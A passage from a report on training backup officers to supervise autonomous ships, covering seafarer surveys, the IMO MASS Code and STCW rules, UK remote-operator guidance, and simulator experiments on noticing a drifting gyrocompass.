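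The ministry's first published question is about crews' workload, and it scheduled an interim report on changes in workload for 5 August 2026 (MLIT, *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します*, 2026). Workload matters to shipowners who are short of seafarers, and the president of the All Japan Seamen's Union has said that the technology will reduce it. But a crew can have less to do because the system is working well or because they have stopped checking it, and a workload survey would show an improvement in both cases.

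Contracts may also affect what the records show. Teknisk Ukeblad's *12 grunner til at sjøfolk har lav tillit til selvkjørende skip* reports that Norway's road authority required the new autonomous ferries on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing, due to begin in autumn 2026, to operate with as little human intervention as possible. This is a sensible target for a designer, but it could make officers feel that a cautious takeover will count against the ferry, and those who feel that way will probably wait longer before taking over.

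### The fear of going dull

The same article describes a study said to be the largest of its kind. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships and sorted their concerns about the safety of self-driving ships into 12 themes. The concerns included equipment problems, such as unreliable sensors or a total loss of power, and jobs that no navigation system does, such as maintenance and evacuating passengers. One respondent did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres if it failed to take the kind of bad-weather route that human crews choose.

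Aalberg was surprised that so many worried most about themselves. They feared that they would grow mentally dull from sitting there and come to depend on the technology. One wrote that crews were already becoming dull because they expected an alarm for everything. Aalberg compares them to drivers used to satellite navigation and an automatic gearbox who suddenly have to manage with a map and a gear lever. A captain whose ferry always steers itself could lose the skill needed in bad weather or an emergency.

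Seafarers in other studies have raised the same concern. An interviewee in *Risks and Benefits of Crew Reduction and/or Removal with Increased Automation* (Hannaford and Van Hassel, 2021) expected people on more automated ships to become less experienced with day-to-day problems. Respondents in Antwerp worried mostly about junior officers, who might never learn to judge traffic for themselves. The officers reached this view, which is close to Bainbridge's argument, from their own work, but it remains a prediction.

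Open answers are useful for finding concerns that researchers would not have thought to ask about, but less useful for ranking them, since someone who writes only about power failures may be just as worried about losing skills. The 12 themes show what officers worry about, but not what share of the 1,009 respondents holds each view.

### Fewer officers, the same duties

Hannaford and Van Hassel asked closed questions, but of a much smaller group. In early 2019, 42 people in the maritime industry completed their anonymous survey, and 26 of them were sailing as licensed deck officers. The others included regulators, company staff ashore, academics and students. They also interviewed seven people, only two of whom were sailing officers.

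| Statement | Result among the 42 |
|---|---|
| Fewer officers and more automation is safe | 30 disagreed |
| It will reduce the share of navigational accidents | 25 disagreed |
| It will reduce the officer's daily duties | 25 disagreed |
| It will increase overreliance on sensors and overload officers with information | 24 agreed |
| Operators ashore will need experience and credentials like those of deck officers | 33 agreed |

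The first four statements all combined more automation with fewer officers on board. Someone who welcomes better collision avoidance but thinks crews are already too small would have had to disagree that the combination is safe. Several of the Norwegian captains and mates separately asked that automation not become an excuse for cutting the safety crew. The sample is also too small to give a precise estimate. Even if the 42 had been a random sample of the industry, which they were not, the true share expecting overreliance and overload could be anywhere from about 42% to 72%, compared with 57% in the sample.

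The answer about daily duties is the most informative for the backup role, because it is based on knowledge of the job. Hannaford and Van Hassel list what deck officers do when not on watch. On a typical ship, the third mate looks after the firefighting equipment, the second mate plans voyages and maintains the lifeboats, and the chief mate is responsible for cargo, stability and much of the crew's training. A navigation system does none of this work. If a company removes one of the three mates, the other two have to take on that mate's duties, and an officer called to the bridge is more likely to be in the middle of another job.

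Deck officers agreed less strongly than other respondents that complacency would increase. They may know better how they behave on watch, or they may find complacency easier to see in others than in themselves. A questionnaire can't show which explanation is correct.

### Steady trust in an assistant that was never wrong

The Antwerp study looked at a takeover more directly. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues told participants to imagine that they were the master and had just arrived on the bridge after the officer of the watch called them late. Participants looked at still images of the electronic chart and AIS display and described what they noticed and what they would do. They then saw the same images with the assistant's decision and a simple explanation. One scenario was an ordinary encounter, and the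 other added four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy.

Of the 166 people who opened the survey between December 2025 and April 2026, 66 completed it. They were students, professionals and alumni in the Antwerp Maritime Academy's network. About half were captains or officers of the watch, and half of those who reported their time at sea had more than six years.

Scores on a five-point trust questionnaire were almost the same after the easy and hard scenarios. Participants tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements that praised it. Scores did not differ significantly by age or time at sea, although differences between age groups were close to significant in the hard scenario.

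Trust stayed steady, but participants had no reason to lower it. The assistant gave the correct answer in both scenarios, and harder traffic alone is not evidence that the system has become less reliable. The survey therefore couldn't show whether anyone would trust the assistant less once it started to make mistakes.

The same problem affects the finding that participants rarely changed their decisions after seeing the assistant's recommendations. Both the participants and the assistant mostly gave the expected answers, so participants usually had no reason to change theirs. They changed their decisions slightly more often in the hard scenario, which Jirak and colleagues read as a sign that seafarers may be more willing to consult the assistant when traffic is ambiguous. To find out whether officers resist good advice or accept bad advice, the researchers would have needed cases where the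 assistant disagreed with the participants.

In written comments, participants saw the assistant as an extra tool for building situation awareness, a source of confidence for young officers, and a way to save time for deeper analysis. They also pointed out that failed sensors, jamming or false satellite signals would produce wrong advice, and doubted that the assistant could handle a sequence of encounters rather than one at a time. Some expected more distraction and more alarms. These criticisms are sound, and the missing-tanker problem is a case of faulty input.

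### What officers think they will need to know

Officers and other experts broadly agree that the job will change, but they agree less on what deck officers should learn. In the survey by Hannaford and Van Hassel, 32 of the 42 respondents expected that deck officers' skills would change significantly, and the same number thought cadets were not adequately prepared. Several interviewees wanted maritime staff with a strong background in information technology and programming, and some mentioned data analysis. The Norwegian captains and mates asked for knowledge of the particular system, training in monitoring it, and equipment that is simple to operate by hand.

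The Norwegian list is closer to the four abilities. An officer who can write software still won't know, without being told, that a given planner stops tracking a target shortly after it disappears or that a takeover button must be held for five seconds. General computing knowledge may make such facts easier to learn, and a control centre will need some people who have it. But requiring it of every backup officer would use training time that could go into comparing compasses and checking radar echoes.

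In *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, Chan (2024), who led the experiment with the drifting gyrocompass, surveyed 100 seafarers on their trust in autonomous shipping and then interviewed 16 maritime professionals. The interviewees raised concerns about decision-making on board and about legislation, and suggested changes to officer training. Chan used the survey to justify the later work, which included simulator studies with 50 and 60 people, and concluded that training should address behaviour as well as technical knowledge. The studies were independent of one another, so they can't show whether the seafarers who worried most about automation were also the best at catching its faults.

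### Knowing the danger and missing it anyway

Officers are right about the danger of faulty input, but knowing about it doesn't protect them. In Chan's compass exercise, half of the qualified officers never reacted to the drifting gyrocompass, although few officers would deny that a gyrocompass can drift. Officers think of sensor failure when they answer a question about it, but on watch nothing reminds them of it, and the display looks the same as it did an hour earlier.

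There is mixed evidence for the belief that operators ashore should have a deck officer's background. Navigators supervised simulated ferries no better than gamers did, but experience at sea helped people doubt a faulty compass or satellite position.

Officers fear that years of supervising would make them dull. Nobody has properly tested this, since the ferry experiment had people watch for half an hour at most.

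Survey respondents are also unlikely to be typical. A captain who writes a paragraph about autonomous ships probably has stronger feelings than one who skips the question, and the 100 people who left the Antwerp survey early may have been less interested in the technology, or more irritated by it. Jirak and colleagues suspect that still images put some of them off. The bias could make opinion look more or less favourable than it is, so nobody can correct for it by assuming a direction.

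A more basic limitation is that most respondents were describing a job they had never done. Two people on each of three Norwegian ships, even with several crews taking turns, probably amount to only a few dozen navigators. The Japanese crews had been sailing with certified systems for less than a year by late 2026. Navigators of highly automated ferries are better placed to describe the work, and *From captain to button-presser* (Veitch et al., 2022) draws on interviews with such navigators. The most useful accounts would come from officers interviewed about a crossing they supervised that morning, with the log at hand. The Japanese ministry plans to collect watchkeepers' observations and navigation data from the same voyages, which would make this possible if someone compares the two.

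## What the rules require and what courses teach

Norwegian captains and mates wanted to know the specific system they would supervise and to be trained in monitoring it. No binding international standard yet sets out what that training should contain. The binding rules on deck officers' skills come from STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping. Governments adopted it in 1978 for ships on which people make the navigation decisions.

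### What a deck certificate already covers

STCW's detailed requirements are in an accompanying code. The 1995 text, *Adoption of the Seafarers' Training, Certification and Watchkeeping Code*, contains the minimum standards governments must maintain and the competences candidates must demonstrate to obtain or renew a certificate. Each country arranges its own teaching and examinations. In the United Kingdom, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) approves training programmes and examines candidates orally. The MCA's *MIN 653 M deck oral exam syllabus* ties both the programmes and the oral exams to the STCW tables.

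Those tables include much of what a backup officer needs. A future officer of the watch must be able to find the errors of the magnetic and gyro compasses, fix the ship's position by landmarks as well as by satellite, explain the limits and delays of radar tracking, apply the collision regulations, and switch between automatic and manual steering. Examiners have tested the skills needed to spot a radar echo without a target symbol for decades.

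The tables do not cover software that chooses a manoeuvre. A candidate can qualify without learning that a planner may treat all distances beyond its safety limit as equally good, or that it may discard a target soon after losing track of it. An officer who passes an examination may still not use the skill on watch. Half the qualified officers in the gyrocompass experiment never reacted to the drift, although finding compass errors is part of the syllabus.

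Officers must renew the certificate every five years, usually by showing twelve months' service in that period. Because only the length of service matters, a year spent watching a system steer a ferry would count as much as a year spent judging traffic. Renewal would therefore not reveal the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted.

IMO is reviewing the whole of STCW. Williams (2025) writes in *IMO Meeting Report* that the review stage ended in February 2025 with more than 500 gaps identified, which a revision stage is to address. Training for autonomous ships has a separate timetable. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, governments agreed on three steps: general provisions in the voluntary MASS Code, then guidance based on experience, and later mandatory standards in "an appropriate IMO instrument". That wording leaves open whether the standards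 will be part of STCW.

### What the MASS Code expects of the person in charge

The MASS Code comes closest to an international job description for the backup officer. Under the text IMO adopted in May 2026, everyone responsible for managing the ship's operations, on board or ashore, should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, supervise the system and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it. They should always be able and prepared to take over from an autonomous function without risk to the task.

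Read literally, that last provision would rule out an officer asleep in a cabin, as in the B ZERO project. A more lenient reading would count the officer as prepared if the alarm comes early enough. The Code supports this reading because it provides for "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness and assume control, but it doesn't specify the number of minutes. The ship's flag state, the country that registers it, would have to set that number. Using the average master's time budget would leave slower officers short of time.

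The provisions on taking control are more precise. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and immediate in effect. The takeover button on the ferry Aratere, with its hidden condition, would have failed this test, while the ferry's small tillers would probably have passed. For ships under remote operation, only one location at a time should have control, and both the ship and the control centre should show clearly which one it is. The crew of the destroyer John S. McCain lacked that knowledge when they thought their steering had failed. (The Code would not have applied to either ship.)

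The text's requirement for explanations is ambitious but vague. Software should be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes", which a neural network that outputs only a rudder command could hardly satisfy. But the same paragraph describes the goal as an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its methods of operation. The provision therefore supports teaching the system's principles more firmly than it supports explaining individual manoeuvres.

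The Code also relies on each autonomous system to detect whether it is still within its operating limits, and an alert should sound when a critical system has passed them or is about to. This works for wind speed or a failed sensor, but not for a tanker missing from the target list. The best protection in the text is a provision that the information the system has obtained, and its analysis, should be accessible "as necessary". A designer could meet this provision by permanently displaying every detected ship or by placing the information three menus deep.

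Under another provision, ships should keep electronic records for at least 30 days, detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions and remote operations, and provide them to the flag state or accident investigators on request. These records could eventually help researchers by showing every takeover and how long it took, but the owner may delete them after 30 days if nobody has requested them.

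### Where the master sits, and who counts as qualified

A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times. The master may work from a control centre if no one is on board, but should be on the ship if anyone else is. Several masters may share a voyage, one at a time, and each needs enough time to become familiar with the situation before taking responsibility.

Under the Code, crew on board need their normal STCW qualifications, training in the technologies on their ship, and evidence that they can operate it. If a control centre is involved, crew and remote operators should practise emergencies and system failures together. The Code covers the officer on board more fully than most of the training documents written since autonomous vessels appeared, but it doesn't specify what the extra training should include or how long it should last.

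The rules for people ashore are less settled. STCW applies to seafarers serving on board ships, which excludes an operator in an office. IMO responded that a flag state "may" consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for jobs in the control centre, and may treat the centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge so that the watchkeeping rules apply there too. According to IMO's records, one delegation objected that nobody had enough experience of control centres to make that comparison, but the working group kept the clause.

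The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, singles out this optional wording in *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026). Yet another provision in the same chapter is that remote operators should be qualified to a level "not less than" that of STCW. The two provisions are compatible if an operator can reach that level without holding the certificate, but the text doesn't explain how to prove this. Flag states could reasonably reach different answers. IMO has left the job's labour and social aspects to the International Labour Organization, according to a paper published by the Council of the EU.

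The Code also lets a flag state count remote work as sea service when an operator renews a certificate. This suits operators who now work ashore full time, but it extends the weakness of the renewal rule, because an operator could keep a seagoing certificate for years without handling a ship.

### The road to a binding code

The Code is for cargo ships, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the lower limit as 500 gross tonnage. The Code's scope follows SOLAS, the main safety convention, so it is aimed at international voyages. The Norwegian and Japanese ships now in service sail domestic routes, and one of them carries passengers, so their own governments decide how far to follow the Code.

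IMO plans to develop the binding version of the Code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036. Until then, an "experience-building phase" is to collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary Code. DNV, a Norwegian classification society (a company that inspects ships and writes technical standards), points out in its summary *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that governments may adopt the binding version before this phase is complete.

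In May 2026 the working group ran out of time to design the phase. Governments also postponed a Saudi Arabian proposal to add provisions on human-automation interaction, agreeing to consider it as experience builds up. The next chance to settle the framework is the committee session on 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), where the group is due to draw up a reporting template. If the template requires ships to report every takeover, with the time from the alarm to the officer's first action, the reports could supply the figures that shipowners have not published.

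### A list of 250 skills, two of them about automated navigation

National authorities have gone into more detail. The MCA's *MGN 703* (2024) is guidance for people who remotely operate small, uncrewed British workboats. Its training list has roughly 250 items in 12 groups, from satellite links and cameras to search and rescue.

The list covers input data well. Operators should monitor the condition of sensors, assess how reliable the navigational information is, allow for compass errors and fix the position by a second method. They should be able to explain how cameras and screens distort their judgement of distance, and respond to jammed or false satellite signals. The requirements for manual control are also practical. Operators demonstrate that they can change steering mode, transfer control between positions, check that the steering and engines respond, and manoeuvre on the back-up system.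 A crew that had practised these steps would have had a better chance of recognising that Manawanui was still on autopilot.

Only two items on the list concern automated navigation. Under one, operators should explain the capabilities and limits of the systems controlling the vessel's navigation, and their own responsibility for intervening. Under the other, they should explain what a manual override does. "Explain" is a weaker standard than "demonstrate", because an operator could explain all three points correctly in a classroom without ever having to decide, in moving traffic, whether a proposed turn was good enough to leave alone. The list does not cover working out why the system chose a manoeuvre, which is a reasonable omission when a person steers the boat from a desk but a serious one when software steers it.

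MGN 703 supplements a certificate of competency but doesn't replace it. The MCA also expects employers to find and fill gaps in each operator's knowledge, and to train them on the particular vessel and control centre.

In June 2025 the MCA began piloting a more formal scheme. MCA (2025) lists certification requirements, course requirements, tables of competences and a record book that operators complete during a period of work in service. The book adds supervised experience to classroom training. MCA's *RO Certification Framework* limits the pilot to unmanned vessels under 24 metres and 500 gross tonnage, but the size of vessel a certificate holder may operate is limited only by their existing deck certificate. A person could therefore train on a ten-metre survey boat and, on paper, be qualified to keep a remote watch on a far larger ship that is slower to turn. The pilot does not yet consider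 crewed ships capable of remote operation, so it leaves out the officer on board.

SeaBot Maritime, a British training company, already runs a course for remote operators with the University of Plymouth. Marine Link's *SeaBot Maritime MASS Remote Operator Training Course Recognized* (2026) reports that the MCA assessed the course while it was being taught at the university's marine station and recognised it against MGN 703. The recognition covers only the Plymouth course. The MCA had first recognised the company's training voluntarily in 2022, before the guidance existed. According to Ocean News' *SeaBot Maritime Advances Safe and Compliant Remote Operations*, the course builds on students' existing maritime experience. Recognition shows that a course matches the list, so it has the list's strengths and gaps. It doesn't show that graduates intervene better than before. SeaBot also belongs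 to the working group that helped the MCA develop the pilot scheme. Companies with practical knowledge are useful in such a group, but they also have an interest in standards that resemble what they sell.

Others have started from the job instead of an existing syllabus. A proposal published by EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency, used 38 task analyses to define four core tasks for a control centre: monitoring, direct control, emergency response and planning. It turns these into eight modules for operators and five for senior staff. One of its roles, managing a fleet and taking direct control of a ship on demand, is almost exactly the backup job. DNV also has a competence standard for control-centre operators, DNV-ST-0324, with a companion scheme for certifying them.

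The table compares the three main documents. "Tested" means candidates must demonstrate the ability to an examiner. "Named" means the document lists the ability but doesn't specify how to test it.

| | STCW deck certificate | MASS Code | MGN 703 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting input data | Tested | Named | Named in detail |
| Understanding why the system acted | Left out | Named indirectly, through verifying decisions and explainable software | Left out |
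| Knowing the system's principles | Tested for radar and autopilots, not for planners | Named | Named in one item on limits |
| Resuming manual control | Tested for ordinary steering | Named | Named, with practical demonstrations |
| Covers an officer on board | Yes | Yes | No |

Nobody has to show an examiner that they can tell a good plan from a poor one. The Storfjorden students had to make that distinction and often failed.

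### Dynamic positioning: months of supervised practice

Shipping has trained officers to supervise complex automation before. A dynamic positioning system uses a computer to hold a vessel in one spot, for instance beside an oil platform or above divers. It combines satellite, acoustic and other position measurements and drives the thrusters to counter wind and current. The operator mostly watches, but if a false measurement makes the system drive the vessel off position, they may have less than a minute to notice, work out which measurement is wrong and take over.

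This is close to the backup officer's job, and the industry responded with much more than a short course. The best-known scheme, run by the Nautical Institute, starts with an introductory course, followed by at least 60 days at sea on a vessel using the system. Trainees then take a simulator course with simulated failures and serve another 60 days or so before a master confirms that they are suitable. To renew the certificate after five years, operators normally need at least 150 more days of experience.

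This order is sensible because trainees see the system working normally before they practise failures, and then return to sea knowing what a failure looks like. A similar scheme for autonomous navigation could put officers on a ship with a working planner, under an experienced colleague, between two periods in the simulator. Perhaps half a dozen such ships are in regular service today, so if each trainee had to spend 120 days on board, they could train only a few dozen people a year.

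The precedent has limits. Nearly every operator on demanding work holds a certificate, so nobody can compare their accident rates with those of a similar group without one. A dynamic positioning system also has a single, visible aim, to keep the vessel where it is, so any movement away is evidence of a fault. A ship avoiding traffic is supposed to leave its track, so its officer has to judge whether the turn is the right one.

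### Electronic charts: everyone trained, and the alarms switched off

The other precedent, electronic chart systems, is less encouraging. IMO's rules made these systems compulsory on most large ships between 2012 and 2018. Officers who use them need STCW training, typically a general course of about 40 hours, and their companies must also familiarize them with the model on board.

The tanker Ovit had such a system when it ran aground in the Dover Strait in September 2013. An inexperienced officer had planned a route across a charted bank. British investigators found that the master and officers could not use the system effectively, although they had trained on that model. The audible alarm did not work, and the officer of the watch took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground.

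Because one badly run ship proves little about training in general, the British and Danish accident investigation bodies studied how officers ordinarily use electronic chart systems (ECDIS). For *Application and usability of ECDIS* (2021), they visited about 30 ships and interviewed more than 150 users. Officers said that seeing the ship's position in real time made their work easier. They were much less happy with the automatic safety functions. The menus were awkward, and alarms went off so often for no useful reason that officers silenced them or chose settings that kept them quiet.

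These people were already trained, so another week in the classroom would probably not have changed much. An officer may fully understand an alarm and still mute it because it is nearly always wrong. Backup officers could mute the early warnings they depend on for the same reason, and no course would make the false ones less tiresome.

The study also shows that problems can go unnoticed when officers hold the right certificates. The investigators learned about the silenced alarms only by going on board and asking. On paper, the introduction of electronic charts was a success, since ships had the equipment and officers had the documents. Authorities that approve training for autonomous ships could plan similar visits from the start, to take place a year or two after the first officers qualify.

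### Does the job need a seagoing licence?

Nobody seriously disputes this for an officer on board, who will also have to moor the ship, fight fires and do everything else the system does not. The disagreement is about staff ashore. Most of the 42 respondents to Hannaford and Van Hassel's survey wanted shore staff to have experience and credentials like those of deck officers, and the MCA has so far taken the same position.

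The argument for requiring a licence is that operators need judgement, and people learn good seamanship mainly by keeping watches. Experienced officers also know how instruments go wrong, as the senior navigators showed with the false satellite position. An operator who has to radio a pilot or another ship's captain needs to know what that person is likely to do next.

However, a deck certificate requires at least a year at sea and covers cargo work, lifeboats and much else that an operator ashore will never use. In one experiment, experienced navigators supervised small ferries no better than gamers did. Also, if crews move ashore, fewer junior officers will get the sea time they need to qualify, and a rule that only former watchkeepers may supervise ships would eventually leave no candidates.

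The strongest evidence on each side concerns a different task, either reacting quickly to traffic on a screen or doubting an instrument that looks normal. A control centre needs people for both tasks, but different people can do them. For example, an operator without a licence could watch several ships and call a licensed officer to take command when necessary. But this adds a handover, which causes delay and risks misunderstanding.

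For now, keeping the licence is the more cautious choice. It guarantees at least some tested ability in reading instruments and handling a ship, and nobody has yet shown that another qualification does this equally well. But a licence is not sufficient, because it does not show whether its holder understands a planner.

### General principles or one maker's product?

The MCA chose a generic standard for its pilot scheme, which it expects to bring consistency across the industry. Officers can apply generic training on different ships, and it can remain useful after a change of supplier. It is the right place to teach that most planning software predicts straight paths, that tracking software can swap the identities of two ships, and that an officer should look for evidence the system does not use. Colleges can also teach it without a manufacturer's permission.

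No general course on steering systems would have taught the Aratere's crew how to override that ship's takeover button. Officers supervising a planner need similar knowledge of the specific planner they use, including what happens if nobody answers the alarm.

The weakness of specific training is that it goes out of date. The MASS Code provides for a new survey after major software changes and for a review of the ship's operating concept, but its training chapter does not require retraining after an update. If a maker cut the time that the planner keeps a lost target in memory from three minutes to one, the equipment could pass its survey, but officers who had learned the old figure would wait too long before taking over.

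On paper, most authorities now want both training in remote operations and familiarisation on the particular ship, and the MASS Code and MGN 703 each combine the two. But "familiarisation" can mean almost anything. On Aratere it meant a five-minute introduction, passed on second-hand. A stricter version would require every officer, before standing a watch alone, to take control from the system on the actual ship, in open water, while the autopilot is turning the ship. This would take less than an hour, and an assessor could see immediately whether the officer had succeeded.

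## Trials of training: what helps officers notice a failing system

An assessor can see within minutes whether an officer knows how to take control, but it is much harder to tell whether the officer will notice the need to do so when the displays look normal. The most direct test of training for this comes from Newcastle University, where the team that had studied the drifting gyrocompass then examined whether a short lesson would help people notice the drift.

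*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) describes an experiment with 30 qualified officers and 30 cadets, all with at least a year at sea. The researchers divided them into two groups with the same mix of ranks. Immediately before going on watch, each person saw one of two five-minute videos. The behavioural video covered situation awareness, automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement) and complacency. The technical video covered the autopilot, the electronic chart and the radar, and how each might form part of an autonomous ship.

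### One degree a minute

Each participant then spent 30 minutes alone on the bridge of a simulated container ship, heading due west (270°) at 18 knots on autopilot. They had paperwork to fill in, and an alarm unrelated to the fault went off every five minutes. After twelve and a half minutes, the main gyrocompass began to drift by one degree a minute.

As in the earlier experiment, the autopilot followed the false reading, so the ship turned to port by as much as the compass was wrong:

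true heading = 270° − compass error

Ten minutes into the fault, the ship was heading 260°, but the radar display still showed 270°. The autopilot and the radar were using the same wrong heading because both took it from the faulty compass.

Comparing the main gyrocompass with the second one exposed the fault, since the second was working and read about 253° by the end. An officer who switched the radar to the second compass would have seen the turn. The clicking magnetic compass, the moving clouds and the other ships again gave clues outside the displays. An off-track alarm sounded 750 seconds into the fault, when the ship was, by simple geometry, about 0.4 miles from its intended track. The exercise ended five minutes later.

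### Fifteen against three

Only 18 of the 60 noticed the fault. The percentages in the article work out as follows.

| Noticed the fault | Behavioural video | Technical video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified officers | 10 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 30 |
| Cadets | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 30 |
| All | 15 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 18 of 60 |

The researchers compared the groups with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The p-values in the next table are recalculated from the counts above. They match the researchers' findings on which differences are statistically significant (p below 0.05).

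| Comparison | Noticed | p |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified officers: behavioural or technical video | 10 and 3 | 0.03 |
| Cadets: behavioural or technical video | 5 and 0 | 0.04 |
| Behavioural video: officers or cadets | 10 and 5 | 0.14 |
| Technical video: officers or cadets | 3 and 0 | 0.22 |
| Cadets with behavioural video, officers with technical video | 5 and 3 | 0.68 |

With this many comparisons, a p-value of 0.03 or 0.04 is fairly weak evidence. The overall difference between the videos is more convincing, since 15 of 30 against 3 of 30 gives a p-value of about 0.0015. The behavioural group did better by 40 percentage points, but with groups of 30 the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 points.

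The article also concludes that the video mattered more than rank, partly because cadets with the behavioural video did about as well as officers with the technical one. This is weak support, because a statistically non-significant difference between 5 and 3 does not show that the two groups are equal, and qualified officers as a whole noticed the fault more than twice as often as cadets did.

Half of those who noticed the problem did so before the off-track alarm sounded. Of the 51 people who had not reacted by then, 9 did so after the alarm. The fastest participant took 399 seconds, and by then the heading was off by almost seven degrees.

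### From noticing to putting it right

Noticing that something was wrong did not always lead people to the cause. The researchers followed each participant through a sequence of actions:

- 21 people recorded a fault in the logbook;
- 18 called the captain, 15 from the behavioural group and 3 from the technical group;
- 8 switched the autopilot to the second gyrocompass, 5 from the behavioural group and 3 from the technical group;
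- 3 also asked the engine crew to test the steering gear, 2 from the behavioural group and 1 from the technical group.

The article counts only the last three as having diagnosed the fault correctly. This seems strict, because the steering gear was working and switching compasses removed the false reading. But even by the looser standard, only 8 of the 60 fixed the problem.

Of those who noticed the fault, all 3 in the technical group switched compasses, but only 5 of the 15 in the behavioural group did. These numbers are too small to rely on, but they fit the idea that a reminder to stay alert helps people suspect the system, while finding the faulty part takes knowledge of the equipment.

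People who noticed the fault gave much the same answers on a standard workload questionnaire as people who missed it, so staying vigilant did not seem to make the watch harder. However, cadets who had seen the behavioural video reported more physical effort or time pressure than the qualified officers. The article reports no apparent difference between the groups in how much paperwork they completed, but in another account of the same experiment, Chan found a statistically significant difference between the four groups. If the behavioural group did less paperwork, its members may have had more time to look around.

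Participants who missed the fault scored slightly higher on the situation awareness questions than those who caught it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants mostly knew their own ship's course and speed but were vague about other ships. A company that relied on a similar questionnaire after a training course could pass people who would miss a fault.

### What the technical video did not teach

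Chan's transcripts of the videos give good reason to hesitate before concluding from 15 against 3 that officers need less technical knowledge and more awareness of their own weaknesses. The technical video was closer to a product introduction than to a lesson on how the equipment fails. It never mentioned the gyrocompass, and it didn't explain that the autopilot and the radar could share a false heading or that the ship had a second compass for comparison. It described the electronic chart as a useful aid and the radar as reporting the ship's location consistently and accurately.

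A fair test of technical training would have included an explanation of about fifteen seconds, such as "The autopilot steers by the gyrocompass, so if the compass drifts, the ship turns and the heading display stays the same. Compare the two compasses every ten minutes." The experiment can't show whether this would have worked better than the behavioural video, or whether using both would have worked best.

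The behavioural video didn't mention the gyrocompass either, but it warned that as systems improve, faults will become "more infrequent but potentially more harmful". Participants who heard that just before entering the simulator may well have expected a fault, so the video could have acted as a hint about the exercise as much as a lesson for future watches. The article acknowledges that the training was fresh in participants' minds and suggests testing people an hour, a day or a week later, but even a week is short compared with the five years a certificate lasts.

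Every participant in the experiment saw a video, so part of the gap could come from the technical video making people less suspicious. In the team's earlier experiment, which used neither video, 12 of 28 officers and final-phase cadets (43%) noticed a drifting gyrocompass. That is close to the behavioural group's 50% and far above the technical group's 10%. The comparison proves little because the earlier compass drifted three times as fast, which made the turn easier to see. Still, it is reason enough that a repeat of the experiment should first add a control group that sees no video.

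The fault also tested only one part of the backup officer's job. Any turn was a sign of trouble, which would not be true on a ship with a planner. Participants did not have to judge a planner's choice or take over in a close encounter. The experiment does suggest that a five-minute reminder about complacency before a watch may help, and routine use would show whether people stop listening to it.

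### Marking what officers do

The Newcastle researchers recorded each participant's actions every 30 seconds, so they could see how far people got as well as whether they succeeded. *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch, 2025) offers a more general way to do this with behavioural markers, which are observable actions associated with good or poor performance. Instructors in aviation, surgery and other fields already use them. Lynch adapted markers written for teams of people to suit a person working with an automated vessel.

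Markers of good performance include using several sources of information to reach a decision and weighing the system's recommendation before accepting or rejecting it. Relying on a single source is a marker of poor performance. Under such a scheme, an officer who compares the compasses would earn credit even after finding no fault. An officer who happens to look up when the alarm sounds would earn less credit than the result suggests. Lynch also wrote markers for the machine, such as whether it provides relevant information in time, so that an assessor need not blame the operator for a poor display.

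Two people involved in training operators of uncrewed vessels reviewed the markers. Because access to ships was limited, Lynch then looked for them in recordings of two one-hour test flights of uncrewed aircraft. Twenty of the 53 markers for the person's side of the work appeared. None of the markers for backing up a struggling system appeared, because nothing went wrong. The trial shows that an observer can see some of these behaviours in a control room, but not whether people who score well also do well in an emergency.

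Ordinary operations would give assessors little chance to see how officers respond to a failing system. Lynch listed 421 operations for someone supervising an uncrewed survey vessel, and 366 of them arise only in abnormal conditions. Lynch then used the list to predict 510 possible errors, rather than counting mistakes made in practice. The largest group, 166, consisted of leaving out an action, such as failing to take manual control. The analysis suggests that an operator could spend months on duty without practising most of these operations, unless an instructor makes something fail.

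### Other attempts to evaluate training

Japan's MEGURI2040 project has built a control-centre simulator to develop training for remote operators. *Monitoring of One Vessel* (Kato, 2026) reports that 16 officers, most of them captains, used it in pairs, with one monitoring and assisting while the other decided on manoeuvres. The automated system called for a person when another ship was due to pass within about 0.7 miles ahead, or 0.2 miles on other bearings, in less than 12 minutes. In a second experiment, the officers handled a ship with delayed communications.

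Afterwards they rated a list of skills, and every skill's average rating was on the necessary side of neutral. This supports the list but doesn't help a course designer decide what to leave out. Kato recommends drills in set procedures for the person monitoring, discussion of difficult decisions for the person in charge, and experience at sea for both. The recommendation of sea experience is plausible, but it is based on the opinions of experienced seafarers, who were unlikely to rate their own experience as unnecessary. The experiment didn't compare trained operators with untrained ones. *Proposed Competency Requirements and Training Curriculum for RO* (Kondo, 2026), from the same project, sets out a curriculum that teaches all operators to allow for delays when they observe, decide and act.

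*A Remote Operator's Ship Collision Avoidance Performance Evaluation Model* (2025) scores trainee remote operators by comparing their decisions in simulation with those of an AI collision-avoidance system. This gives instructors a consistent standard for ordinary encounters. But if it rewarded agreement with the system, it would be a poor measure of a backup officer, who is there for the occasions when the system is wrong.

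*Reducing Human-Error-Related Maritime Accidents Via Simulation-Based Training* describes a larger study of general bridge training, with 120 maritime professionals and 30 scenarios. The study compared performance before and after debriefing, but people can improve simply by repeating the exercise. To attribute any improvement to the debriefing, researchers need a comparison group that repeats the exercise without one.

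### Skills that go unused

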